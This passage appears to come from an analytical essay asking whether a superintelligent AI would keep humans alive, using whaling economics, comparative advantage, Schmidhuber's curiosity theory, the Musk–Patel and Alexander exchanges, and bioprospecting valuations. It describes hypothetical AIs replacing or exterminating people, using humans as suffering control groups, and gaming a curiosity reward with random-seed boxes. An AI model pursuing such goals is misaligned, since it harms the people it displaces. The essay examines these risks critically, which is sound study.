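An owner might also value the whales for being alive. Munro and Sumaila explain that this "existence value" is easy to add to the equation and can effectively limit the killing, even when the last whale costs no more to catch than the first. They expect it to influence a government more than a company, because the benefit goes to everyone who is glad that whales exist, and a company can't charge them for it.

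Even when the owner is patient, Clark's rule protects only the stock, not the individuals in it. With a discount rate of zero, the owner in the example would keep the stock at 50,000 whales and still kill 1,000 every year. Patience may also be rare, because a profit-seeking owner's discount rate is usually the return available elsewhere. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the possibility that AI could make economies grow by 25% a year or more. Neither whales nor people can breed nearly that fast, so an agent that could earn such returns would have little reason to save a breeding stock of either for later harvests.

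### Comparative advantage and upkeep

A worker is useful every day, unlike a whale, which is useful to a whaler only once, when it dies. Economists since the English economist David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century have argued that a strong party gains by trading with a weak one even if the strong party is better at everything. The argument relies on comparative advantage, which is the ability to produce something while giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would.

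Suppose a strong agent can make 100 widgets or 100 reports in an hour, and a weak one can make 1 widget or 2 reports. The strong agent is far faster at both, but it gives up one widget for every report it writes, while the weak agent gives up only half a widget. Suppose the weak agent spends an hour writing two reports and trades them to the strong agent for three-quarters of a widget each. The weak agent gets 1.5 widgets, when it could have made only 1 in that hour. The strong agent gives away 1.5 widgets, but it can make 2 in the time it would have needed to write the reports itself. Both are better off, and they would be even if the strong agent were a million times faster at everything.

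The strong agent won't pay more than one widget for a report, since it can write its own at that cost. The weak agent can therefore earn at most 2 widgets an hour. But keeping the weak agent alive takes land and energy that the strong one could use to make, say, 5 more widgets an hour. Since the strong agent gains at most 2 widgets an hour from the reports, it loses at least 3 for every hour it keeps the weak one.

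This is consistent with Ricardo's argument, which concerns two parties that continue to exist whether or not they trade. In his example, England sells cloth to Portugal and buys wine. England doesn't decide whether the Portuguese exist, and it can't take their vineyards.

Progress can make things worse for the weak agent. If the strong agent becomes twice as fast at making both widgets and reports, it still gives up one widget for each report, so the weak agent still earns 2 widgets at most. But if the same progress lets the strong agent get twice as much out of an acre, keeping the weak agent means giving up 10 widgets instead of 5. Progress can also help the weak agent. If the strong agent learned to grow the weak one's food on a tenth of the land, and land made up most of the upkeep, the weak agent might again earn enough to cover its upkeep.

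If the weak agent owned its land and the strong one respected that ownership, the weak agent could live there without earning anything, or rent the land out for nearly 5 widgets an hour and buy what it needed. Its property would then protect it, and trade would merely make it richer.

### Whether anyone would trade with ants

In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin describe a common comparison in which people are to advanced AI as ants are to people. People who doubt that such an AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. They usually assume that ants have nothing we want.

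But ants could do useful work for us. They could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue into cracks, keep other insects off crops, or leave the kitchen when asked. We can't take this work by force, as we could take a hoard of sugar, because the ants have to do it. They would also need little in return, since a million of them might eat a couple of kilos of food a day. So perhaps we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them for it, whereas an AI could tell us both. If this is right, the comparison with ants is misleading, and people could have paid work for some time even if machines overtook them at most things, because machines are unlikely to overtake them at everything at once.

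This is a good answer to the view that weakness alone makes a being useless. However, ants would need more than a language to be partners. They would also have to remember and keep a bargain, and organise themselves for jobs they didn't evolve to do. Dogs understand some of what people want, but people seldom bargain with them. Instead, people own dogs and breed from the ones whose behaviour they like.

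A more serious problem is that the stronger agent may find a replacement that uses resources better. A talking ant colony would keep the job of cleaning pipes only until somebody made a cheaper robot or bred ants that did the same work on half the sugar. In the widget example, the strong agent could likewise use the land and energy that support its partner to make either 5 widgets or 5 reports an hour. It would therefore get more of what it was buying by removing the partner and using those resources itself.

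Removing a partner may also reduce the strong agent's output for a while, because the partner may fight and the replacement takes time to build. Suppose the strong agent would lose 60,000 widgets this way and then gain 3 widgets an hour from the replacement. It would recover the loss in 20,000 hours, or a little over two years. An agent that cared only about the next twelve months would therefore keep its partner, while a patient one would replace it. Patience has the opposite effect with whales, because killing them brings in money now and loses income later, which suits an impatient owner. A patient master would therefore help a weak being that is worth most dead but harm one that is due for replacement.

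The weaker partner's ability to fight can also make it less worth keeping. If a few people in every thousand might sabotage the machines they work with, an agent has to guard against everyone, which makes people more expensive to keep.

### Work that isn't worth automating

Some economists expect people to keep their jobs even after machines can do everything, because the machines will be needed for other work. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or "compute". In his model, compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

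For each kind of work, let L be the amount that people do, Q the compute that goes into it, and α the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. The total amount done is

X = L + Q/α

A person who does one unit of this work frees α units of compute for something else. If one more unit of compute would produce output A, the person's work is worth at most A times α, and in a competitive market nobody will pay more than that. A therapist whose work takes a huge amount of compute to imitate can earn a lot, even if a machine could do the job just as well.

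Restrepo then separates bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth. Energy production and scientific research are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics are probably supplementary. He proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside them. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, because the compute has better uses. Fortune (2026) summarized this by saying that most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing.

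Restrepo explains why people and machines won't each stick to the work they are relatively best at, as Ricardo's argument might suggest they should. If people did half of the bottleneck work and machines the other half, the machines' half would grow every year while the people's half stayed the same size, and growth would stall, so the machines move into both halves. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and its costs set the price. In the widget example, a report would then sell for exactly one widget, so the weak agent would earn the full 2 an hour but never more.

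Wages stop rising with the economy once compute limits them. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers might one day do 10^54. At the higher figure, ten billion people's brains would do 10^28 operations a second, or one part in 10^26 of the computers' total. Workers' share of income therefore falls towards zero.

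Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could move to a zone without AGI and work there as before, so their pay can't be less than what they would produce there. He adds that the argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. In a published reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise the same problem, citing rare earth minerals, space and energy. They consider the gain to workers much less certain than Restrepo does.

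This exception normally applies to a weaker being that has to be kept alive. The workers in Restrepo's model don't eat or take up land, so keeping them costs nothing and anything they produce is a gain. Real people need farmland and energy, which an AGI economy would also use. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that people own land just as they own their labor, so their total income from everything except compute would still rise. But a rise in the total wouldn't help someone who owns no land and whose wage no longer buys food. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Barnett (2025) put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 33% within 20 years and 67% within a century. These figures are rough because they depend on how fast the number of machines grows relative to the other inputs to production.

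The period before this could be long. Thompson and colleagues note that many tasks would now cost far more to do with AI than with people. They cite a 2024 analysis of jobs that computer vision could already take over, which found that employers would still save money by using people for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also doubt that compute can replace people everywhere. Spectators watch athletes partly because they are human and have to struggle, so a faster machine wouldn't be a substitute. Such jobs depend on spectators who care about human struggle, though, and a more capable agent might not care about it.

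Later models tend to be less hopeful about wages. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms pay a person more than the rental price of a machine only if that person's advantages, weighted by what the firm needs, add up to more than zero. In one scenario, as AI systems improve, people who are good at coordinating others move from human teams to teams of AI systems and keep their jobs. People whose strength was their own output lose theirs, and wages fall for both groups. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes human comparative advantage as increasingly limited to two shrinking areas, physical work and work whose results are hard to measure. It treats even people's advantage in unfamiliar situations as provisional, because AI systems are learning to simulate the physical world.

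Restrepo assumes that employers pay workers what they contribute and that people keep what they own. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to change how income is shared, so that workers no longer receive what they contribute. An agent strong enough to take the farmland wouldn't have to rent it or pay wages. It would only have to compare what people produce there with what it could produce there itself, which in the widget example is 2 against 5.

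## Curiosity as a reason to keep a being alive

An agent that gains nothing from a weaker being's labor may still want to find out how the being works. A being doesn't have to do a job well to be novel, so even one that is slow and needs a lot of resources can interest the agent. But that interest fades as the agent learns about the being. Whether a curious agent would keep people alive depends on how quickly it would learn what there is to learn about them, and on what else it could study instead.

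### Counting saved bits

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives an exact account of what makes a thing interesting. He treats learning as compression. An observer stores everything it has seen and looks for regularities that let it store the same data in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity takes a few lines to write down, but anyone who knows it can describe many falling apples without listing each apple's position at every moment. Einstein's theory covered some cases that Newton's got wrong, so it saved more bits.

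In this theory, a thing is beautiful to an observer to the extent that the observer can describe it briefly. Someone who has seen many faces can remember a typical face and then note only how each new one differs from it. A face close to the typical one needs few notes, so it looks beautiful. (Schmidhuber writes at one point that beauty is proportional to the number of bits, but he calls the shortest description the most beautiful, so beauty has to rise as the number falls.) Interestingness is the rate at which beauty changes:

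I ~ ∂B/∂t

Here B is how beautiful an observer finds something at time t, and I is how interesting the observer finds it. A thing is interesting while its description is getting shorter, and the faster the description shrinks, the more interesting it is.

Suppose an observer records a bird's song and at first needs 1,000 bits to store it. On the first day it notices that the bird repeats a few phrases, which cuts the description to 600 bits. On the second day it works out the order of the phrases and gets down to 450. Two more days bring it to 400 and then 395. Schmidhuber sets the reward equal to the number of bits saved, so the observer earns 400, 150, 50 and 5. By the fourth day the observer finds the song more beautiful than before, because its description is shorter, but hardly interesting, because the description has almost stopped shrinking.

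The observer may well lose interest in a being and leave before fully understanding it. Schmidhuber says that an observer also gets bored with a thing when progress on it takes more effort than progress elsewhere. If a second bird yielded 100 bits a day, the observer should move on after two days, because a third day with the first bird would yield only 50.

Data can interest an observer only if the observer doesn't understand it yet but is able to learn it. Darkness is boring from the start because the observer can already predict everything it will see. White noise on a screen is also boring from the start, since the observer can never learn to predict it. In both cases, the observer can't shorten its description of what it sees any further.

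Schmidhuber writes that the real goal of many intelligent systems is to solve problems set from outside, and that curiosity helps them when rewards for doing so are rare. His agent follows its curiosity when it sees no way to get more of those rewards. So if it were built to produce steel and found a use for the bird's marsh, it would take the marsh on the first day, even though the song was still worth 400 bits.

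### Fascinated until they understand

In talks and interviews, Schmidhuber has applied the idea to people. He expects AIs to be fascinated by life, and by the civilization they came from, as long as they don't fully understand it. After that, he thinks they will be interested mainly in one another, much as people are interested mainly in other people and rarely in ants.

Schmidhuber thinks the AIs' lack of interest could protect humans well. People have lost interest in most ants but haven't set out to exterminate them, and there are still a great many of them. He also points out that animals compete most with their own kind, because they want the same things.

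An agent that doesn't care about people has no reason to hunt them down, but it also has no reason to avoid hurting them. A builder who pours concrete over an ants' nest usually hasn't thought about the ants. Ants survive this indifference partly because a colony can live in the space people leave over, such as a crack in the pavement. People need farmland, fresh water and air with a particular mix of gases, so an agent with large plans for the Earth's surface could easily kill them by accident.

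### Rocks, robots and Mars

Elon Musk expects more from curiosity than Schmidhuber does. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he said that a "maximally curious" AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He gave the example of Mars, which he finds much duller than Earth. Scott Alexander quotes these remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Musk preferred curiosity to programmed morality because somebody would have to decide whose morality to program, and because he feared that an AI trained to be good could become the opposite. He called his plan the best he could come up with.

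Musk explained the steps of his argument in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to exist and be curious, so it will want intelligence to last and spread. In his view, it will also be curious about where humanity is going and so will want humanity to continue, because seeing what becomes of people is more interesting than a future with "a bunch of rocks". He said that these were probabilities and that an AI might not stick to its mission.

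Patel pointed out that humans also try to understand the universe, and they aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people could exterminate all chimpanzees but have chosen to make protected zones for them instead. He didn't address how the chimpanzees have fared in those zones.

Patel then asked whether humans are the most interesting way to arrange their atoms. Musk said that they are more interesting than rocks. "But we're not as interesting as the thing it could turn us into," Patel replied. Patel's comparison is the right one, because a curious agent would compare people with the most interesting thing it could make from the same land, energy and matter, just as the farmer has to compare her donkey with the sheep she could keep instead.

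Musk answered that an AI should want variety as well as quantity. Getting rid of humanity would free enough material for very few extra robots, all identical, and the AI would lose the information that humanity contains and never see how people might have developed. Schmidhuber's formula supports him, because an observer that already understands one robot saves almost no bits by studying an exact copy. Even a fairly dull human would therefore be worth more to it than another copy.

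However, the AI doesn't have to make copies. Patel said that it could build a million different kinds of robot, and Musk didn't explain why people would still be worth having among them. A new kind of robot also has an advantage over people, because an AI trained on human writing already knows a great deal about humans but hasn't started learning about the robot. In the bird example, people might already be at 450 bits when the robot is at 1,000. Patel allowed that the AI might keep people on Earth while its robots took other star systems. He suggested that Musk was in some sense a doomer who thought an AI "just keeps us around because we're interesting". Musk said he was trying to be realistic, since nobody could stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than humans.

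Later in the conversation, Musk described his theory that if our world is a computer simulation, the most interesting outcome is the most likely one, because whoever runs the simulations will switch off the boring ones, as people do with their own. He was half joking, but the people in such a world would survive only as long as it stayed interesting. People whom an AI spared only because it found them interesting would be in the same position.

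In December 2026 Musk gave a different reason for keeping people, in an interview for *God Coded*, a podcast from Tablet magazine. According to the edited Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that humans should remain as a last safeguard because nobody can be sure yet how robust digital intelligence is, while humans have proved adaptable and resilient, at least on Earth. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports the same argument. People would then be useful as a backup, and safe for as long as the machines doubted their own robustness. A machine that had run without trouble for a thousand years, or had built itself a sturdier backup, would no longer need them.

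Some of Musk's other remarks in the interview are hard to reconcile with the idea that people will stay interesting. He said that many people seem like NPCs, the characters in a video game that the software controls. *Elon Musk Says Common People Are Just NPCs With Limited Dialogue Trees* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that they are "definitely human" but "stay in their lane". His example was a shopkeeper in a game who, on hearing that the world is ending, asks whether you want to buy a crossbow. If one man already finds many people this predictable, an observer that could think millions of times as much would presumably find nearly everyone predictable. Musk could answer that a society can be unpredictable even when most of its members aren't, since nobody can forecast a revolution by talking to one shopkeeper. But that would give the AI hardly any reason to keep the shopkeeper alive,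 as long as the society continued.

Musk also compared a superintelligence looking at human alliances and wars to people watching tribes of chimpanzees. In Huxiu's translation, the chimpanzees attack each other and make up a few days later, while the people take notes. The comparison is a good one, and it shows that an observer can be interested in chimpanzees, take notes on their war and still let them die. Musk's favorite picture of the future comes from Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which very powerful machines look after humans and help them flourish. Those machines are fond of people, and Musk would need an argument other than curiosity to explain why.

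### Fruit flies and control groups

Alexander likes curiosity and shares Musk's unease about programming one group's morality into a machine. But he thinks a maximally curious AI would be dangerous. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he writes, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". Their curiosity has greatly benefited the species, because laboratories breed the flies in enormous numbers, but the individual flies live in bottles until somebody needs them for an experiment.

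A curious agent has no particular reason to prefer happy people to miserable ones. Alexander suggests that it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. This would make sense if it wanted to know what makes people flourish. An observer can see that people with gardens are more cheerful, but can't tell whether gardens cheer people up or cheerful people take up gardening. An experimenter can find out by choosing at random who gets a garden. So the more an agent wants to know about causes, the more reason it has to interfere, and that could include causing hunger, grief and pain, since some of what is worth knowing about people concerns them.

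Alexander doesn't mention one limit to this argument, which is that people behave differently in tanks than they do when free. An agent that wanted to know how free people live would have to leave some of them free, and they would have to be unaware of the study or used to it. This is probably the best reason a purely curious agent could have for giving anyone a tolerable life. But it would apply only to as many people as the study needed, and only until the study ended.

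Alexander expects a curious AI to eventually stop studying human flourishing. Scientists have occasionally set up colonies of very happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then returned to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns. In the same way, he says, an AI that had studied human flourishing for a thousand years might decide that intelligent lizard-people, like the second bird in the earlier example, sounded more interesting.

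He also doubts that the AI would find the same things about us interesting as we do. Perhaps our fingerprints form in a complex way, while our taste in food depends on a few receptors on the tongue. The AI might then find fingerprints more interesting, grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge. The example is deliberately silly, but Schmidhuber's theory allows for it, because under it how interesting a thing is depends on what the observer already knows and can learn. An AI would differ from us in both, so it might not share our interest in, for example, other people's love affairs, which comes partly from being people ourselves.

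Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI curious in the intended sense. Developers can reward an AI for behavior that looks curious, and it may pass all their tests by exploring jungles and sending probes to distant moons. But many goals would produce this behavior. The AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could fully achieve by emptying the solar system. Or it might be curious about whatever is most complex and replace people with random noise, which is more complex than they are.

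Schmidhuber's definition rules out both an empty solar system, which is like the dark room, and noise, which is boring because nobody can learn to compress it. So a more careful definition of curiosity removes some of the bad outcomes. But Alexander also predicts that, for most formal definitions, the thing that best satisfies the definition will be something we would find very boring. Yudkowsky had already described such a thing for Schmidhuber's definition in 2009.

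### A box with a secret seed

Computers can turn a short string of digits, called a seed, into a very long string that looks random. Cryptographers have designed generators whose output nobody can, in practice, distinguish from noise without the seed. Anyone with the seed can run the generator and reproduce the whole string.

Yudkowsky objects that an agent that wants compression progress could build devices that produce strings that look random and then reveal the seed. Suppose a sealed box picks a 256-bit seed and uses it to print a billion binary digits. The agent can find no pattern, so it needs a billion bits to store them. The box then displays the seed. Now the agent needs to store only the seed and a short program, perhaps a few thousand bits in all, which saves almost a billion bits. The box then picks a new seed and repeats the process.

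Schmidhuber says that a curious agent seeks out data that it can't compress yet but expects to compress later. White noise is boring because the agent expects never to make sense of it. The box's output fits Schmidhuber's description, since the agent knows that it will soon make sense of that output. He also describes curiosity as a desire to create such data as well as discover it, so his theory doesn't favor patterns that were already in the world.

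People would compare poorly with the box. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store sensory input at about 100,000 bits a second for a lifetime of 3 billion seconds, or 300 trillion bits. Even if an observer could compress all of that to nothing, a box printing 10 billion digits a second would match that saving in a little over eight hours.

A defender of Schmidhuber could reply that the agent learns something only from the first box. After that it knows the rule that turns seeds into strings, and each new seed only supplies another number to put into it. One could therefore reward the agent for improving its general method of compression rather than for every bit it saves. This is a good reply to the box as described, but a box could also change the rule each time, by combining simple operations in a new way, and reveal the rule along with the seed. The agent would then learn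 a new rule every time, and there are far more such rules than any agent could get through.

An agent with only Schmidhuber's goal would have no reason to agree that it had stopped being curious and was just cheating, though most people would say so and may be right about what "curious" means. To exclude the box, its designers would have to say what makes some regularities worth learning and others not, and they would probably end up describing human tastes. If the agent then protected people, it would be because its designers had managed to give it those tastes, a step Musk wanted curiosity to make unnecessary.

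### Records in place of people

In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that found people fascinating could keep records of them and wouldn't need to keep the people alive. A historian of ancient Rome, for example, might love to meet a Roman but can have a happy career without meeting one.

Schmidhuber's theory makes this worse for people than it may seem, because the first rule for his curious agent is to store everything and never throw data away. Its reward comes from finding shorter descriptions of what it has stored. In the bird example, the observer could have recorded the song on the first morning, let the bird die at noon, and still earned most of its 605 bits from the recording. By his figures, the sensory record of a whole human life would take up about 37 terabytes, which fits on two of the largest hard drives now on sale.

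Musk's reply to Patel partly answers this point. A record contains only what has already happened, and he thinks an AI would want to see what humanity does next. An observer also can't run new tests on a recording. If it wonders on the fifth day whether the bird would sing differently in the rain, it needs the living bird to find out. Living people can surprise an observer in ways their letters can't, so the observer loses something when they die, and it can't be sure in advance how much.

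An AI could use simulations to learn what records don't show. Alexander thinks it might be more efficient for the AI to dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and then run simulated people through whatever situations it wants to know about. Many of the simulated people could be crude, like the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who have few traits besides preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals because they were inconvenient, and run simulations until it had learned the general principles of intelligent life. It would then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

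He says he doesn't know whether the simulated people would be conscious. If they were, some readers might count a good simulation as a kind of survival. But a curious AI would simulate people only in as much detail as its questions required, and it would stop when it had its answers.

### Whether people could stay interesting

All of these replies assume that an observer will eventually run out of things to learn about us. This is true of a recorded song, because nobody can save more than the 1,000 bits it contains. But a living bird may make up a new song every spring, and human beings, who are much more inventive, produce new slang, music and religions. Each generation reacts against the one before. People also react to predictions about themselves, so an observer who published its forecasts would have to start again. If people produce new patterns as fast as the observer learns the old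 ones, their description never settles at 395 bits.

Weaker beings may be hard to imitate. For some systems, as far as anyone knows, there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to let them do it. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls such systems computationally irreducible. If human history is like this, an agent that wants to know how it turns out has to let it run, either with real people or in a simulation detailed enough to require a great deal of computation.

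This is a much better case than the comparison with rocks, but it works only if people keep doing things that the observer can learn to predict and hasn't yet. If their behavior is irreducible because it depends on millions of accidents, most of it will look like noise to the observer, which is boring. A bird's new songs in the spring meet the condition only while they differ in kind. If every song is in the same style, the observer learns the style, and the yearly reward might fall from 600 bits to 200 and then 60. The bird must then invent new styles, and after enough of them the observer may start to see how it invents them. Similarly, a human critic who has read four hundred crime novels can often guess the ending of the next one, even if its author has never written that ending before.

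The claim about resources is easier to check, at least roughly. The first supercomputers to do 10^18 operations a second, the higher of Restrepo's two estimates for a human brain, drew about 20 megawatts, while a human body runs on about 100 watts. The gap is smaller if we count the land needed to grow a person's food. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland for each person, and solar panels covering that much land would supply about 80 kilowatts. At the higher estimate, such a machine would need about 250 times as much land to do the brain's work as the person needs for food. At the lower estimate, a hundredth of the higher one, it would need only two or three times as much.

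So at present, keeping people alive may well take fewer resources than simulating them. The advantage could be much larger if a faithful simulation had to include the chemistry inside each cell. It would be smaller if the agent could learn most of what it wanted from crude copies, and it would shrink as computers got more efficient. A superintelligence would presumably be good at improving their efficiency.

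Even if people kept supplying new patterns and nothing could imitate them with few resources, the agent might not need everyone. Ten villages don't produce ten times as many new customs as one, because people in different places often invent the same ones. Suppose the agent keeps a share N of the present population and can make 100√N discoveries a year by watching them, but supporting them takes land and energy that it could have used to make 200N discoveries through other experiments. Keeping everyone would yield 100 discoveries and forgo 200, so the agent would rather keep nobody than everybody. It does best by keeping one-sixteenth of the population, or 500 million out of eight billion people, which yields 25 discoveries and forgoes 12.5.

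If upkeep were ten times as high, the agent would keep about 5 million people alive. If upkeep were 50N or less, it would keep everyone alive. The formula is invented, and a different one would give different numbers. But as long as each additional person adds less than the one before to what the agent can learn, it may want humanity to survive without wanting to keep most people alive.

The defense therefore protects people in general only if a large population living freely gives the agent more to learn than anything else it could do with the same resources, including building simulations, new creatures and boxes with secret seeds. This must also remain true as the agent gets better at learning and building. Nobody has shown either, and it is hard to see how anyone could before such an agent exists. Musk compares people with rocks, Mars and identical robots, and people are more interesting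 each time, but a curious agent could easily make something more interesting than any of the three.

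## What an unstudied species is worth for its information

Bioprospecting is the search for useful products in wild organisms. A drug company that tests wild plants wants to know which chemicals they contain, and like a curious observer, it can lose interest in a plant once it has found out. But the company also has to put a price on that information, so economists have been able to estimate what it would pay to keep an untested species alive. This makes bioprospecting the best-measured case of keeping living things for the information they may provide.

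According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services*, the American company Merck paid Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute a million dollars in advance in the early 1990s, and promised royalties, for exclusive access to its collections. The institute's director speculated that bioprospecting would soon earn the country more than coffee exports, which brought in $300 million a year. The hope had some basis. Resources' *Biodiversity Prospecting* noted in 1997 that nearly a quarter of American prescription medicines contained active ingredients from plants, and that doctors treated leukemia with medicines from the rosy periwinkle of Madagascar.

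### One more species among 250,000

In *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research* (1996), Simpson, Sedjo and Reid calculated the most a company could lose from having one fewer species to test. They found that the loss would be modest even under favorable assumptions.

A company looking for a useful chemical loses little when an unstudied species dies out. If the chemical is common, the company will find it somewhere else. Coffee and tea both contain caffeine, for example, so a company looking for caffeine needs only one of them. If the chemical is very rare, the species that died out almost certainly didn't contain it.

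Suppose a company can already test n species for a certain drug. Each has the same chance p of containing it, each test costs c, and a success is worth R. The company stops at the first success, because it can discover the drug only once. One more species at the end of the queue therefore matters only if all the others fail, which has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The company then pays c for a chance p of winning R, so the extra species is worth

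v = (pR − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that finding a particular drug is worth $1 million, that tests are free, and that there are 100 other species to test. If each species has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the drug, one more species is worth about $905. At 1 in 100 it is worth about $3,660, but at 1 in 10 it is worth less than $3, because one of the others will almost certainly contain the drug. With 10,000 other species, one more is never worth more than about $37, whatever the chance that each contains the drug.

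Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, list the figures that Simpson and colleagues used: 250,000 plant species, a cost of $3,600 per test and revenue of $450 million per success. Simpson and colleagues chose the chance of success that makes one extra species worth the most, about 1 in 83,000. At that chance, a test brings in $5,400 on average, for a profit of $1,800. But the extra species adds value only if every other species fails, which has a chance of about 5%, so it adds about $90 to one search. With ten or eleven searches a year forever and a discount rate of 10%, the extra species is worth about $9,400.

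This is the highest value on the curve. Costello and Ward describe a chance of 1 in 10,000 as more typical, and at that chance the extra species would add less than a millionth of a dollar to each search.

Companies would have to save land to save species, and clearing a tenth of a forest usually kills off far less than a tenth of its species, since most of them also live in the rest. Western Ecuador had 0.00875 plant species per hectare that grew nowhere else, the highest density of the 18 regions Simpson and colleagues considered. Based on a standard formula from biology, they assumed that each hectare cleared would destroy a quarter of that number. Multiplying by $9,400 per species gives about $21 a hectare, which a farmer could easily outbid. The lowest figure for any of the regions is about 20 cents a hectare.

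Simpson and Sedjo (1996), in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*, compare the value of unstudied species with that of water in the old puzzle about diamonds and water. Nobody can live without water, yet a glass of it is cheap because water is plentiful. They accept that living things as a whole matter greatly to medicine. But people usually clear land a piece at a time, and each piece may be worth less to science than to a farmer.

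### Plants that healers already use

Rausser and Small (2000), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that a sensible search doesn't go in random order. Plants can't run away from insects, so many make poisons, especially in deserts and rainforests. Frogs have no hard shell and protect themselves with toxins. One team screened the venom of only 70 kinds of snake and found a drug against blood clots that was good enough for human trials. Biologists therefore often know where to look first, and a company will pay extra for a species that seems promising because it may save the cost of testing many others.

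Suppose local healers use a root for muscle pain, so it has a 20% chance of containing the drug a company wants. The company can also test an unlimited supply of other plants, each with a 1% chance, and every test costs $1,000. Without the root, the company expects to need 100 tests, which cost $100,000. If it tests the root first, it pays $1,000 and has an 80% chance of still needing the $100,000 search, so it expects to spend $81,000. The root is therefore worth $19,000 to the company, even though the supply of other plants is unlimited.

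As long as the search is worth doing at all, a more lucrative drug makes the company richer without making the root worth more. But if a better laboratory cut the cost of testing to $10, the root would save the company only $190. Rausser and Small prove that when leads are abundant, cheaper testing lowers the value of every promising lead. A more capable agent would presumably test things much more cheaply than we do, so it would have less reason to preserve the species that looked most useful.

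Rausser and Small used their model to calculate a value of $9,177 for a hectare in Western Ecuador. They warned that the figure was illustrative, not a rigorous estimate, but thought values of this size could pay for conservation.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Knowing where to look explains little of the more than 400-fold gap between $21 and $9,177. Costello and Ward tested this by keeping Rausser and Small's numbers and shuffling the order of the search. The value of land in western Ecuador fell only to $8,836. When the company searched the least promising places first, the land was still worth $8,455.

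Most of the gap comes from other assumptions. Rausser and Small counted only the 39,605 plant species in their 18 regions, which multiplies the value by 12.5 because the company has fewer alternatives. They also assumed in effect that losing a tenth of the land means losing a tenth of its leads, which multiplies the value by 4. More searches each year and cheaper tests each multiply it by 2.5, and a small coding error adds another 10%. Together these changes raise the value from $21 to $7,095. Differences in quality between regions raise it to $8,836, and searching in the best order adds the last 4%.

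Costello and Ward then looked for the best available figures for each input and calculated the values again for 34 regions.

| Estimate | Value of the best hectare |
|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | $21 |
| Rausser and Small | $9,177 |
| Costello and Ward, all species equally promising | $1.23 on average |
| Costello and Ward, most promising species first | $14 on average |

Prior knowledge may matter more than the 4% implies, since it raises the average about elevenfold with the new inputs. But $14 is still very little for a hectare, and Costello and Ward were generous in assuming that the best species were more than 50 times as promising as the worst. The most favorable set of inputs, with all species equally promising, gives about $300.

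Companies behaved much as the low estimates would predict. Costello and Ward report that Merck invested less than $5 million in its celebrated arrangement with Costa Rica, and that by 2002 the arrangement had led to no major discovery that benefited both the company and conservation. In 2005 another company, Diversa, announced two products from Costa Rican organisms, a fluorescent protein and an enzyme for making cotton.

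The value of a species rises as others disappear. Costello and Ward calculate that if only 62,500 plant species were left, the best hectare would be worth about $700 on average. They suggest that bioprospecting might therefore serve as a last defense after a mass extinction, though by then most plant species would already be gone.

### Noah's list

An agent that has decided to spend something on saving species has to choose among them. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagines Noah with an ark too small to hold every species. Boarding a species raises its chance of survival, as protecting its habitat might, but doesn't guarantee it. Weitzman compares species to libraries, which hold some books that no other library has and some that others have too.

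Noah wants a simple list that tells him whom to board first. Weitzman's formula for a species' place on it is

priority = (D + U) × ΔP / C

In Weitzman's formula, D is the species' distinctiveness, which depends on how distantly it is related to the others. U is whatever else makes it worth having. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) gives the cuteness of pandas and the usefulness of goats as examples. ΔP is how much protection would raise the species' chance of survival, and C is what that protection costs. In his earlier *What to Preserve*, Weitzman complains that people often say "diversity" when they want to save the whooping crane because it is beautiful or majestic. His formula also counts beauty, but as part of U rather than D.

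Here are three invented species. D and U are in the same units, and costs are in millions of dollars.

| Species | D | U | Rise in chance of survival | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard with no close relatives | 10 | 0 | 30 points | 3 | 1.0 |
| Popular bear | 2 | 10 | 30 points | 6 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary mouse | 1 | 1 | 40 points | 2 | 0.4 |

With $6 million, Noah protects the lizard fully and spends the remaining $3 million on the bear, which gets half the possible protection. The mouse gets nothing, even though it is the cheapest to protect and protection would help it most. If Noah cared only about distinctiveness, the bear's priority would fall to 0.1 and the mouse's to 0.2, so he would protect the mouse fully before spending anything on the bear.

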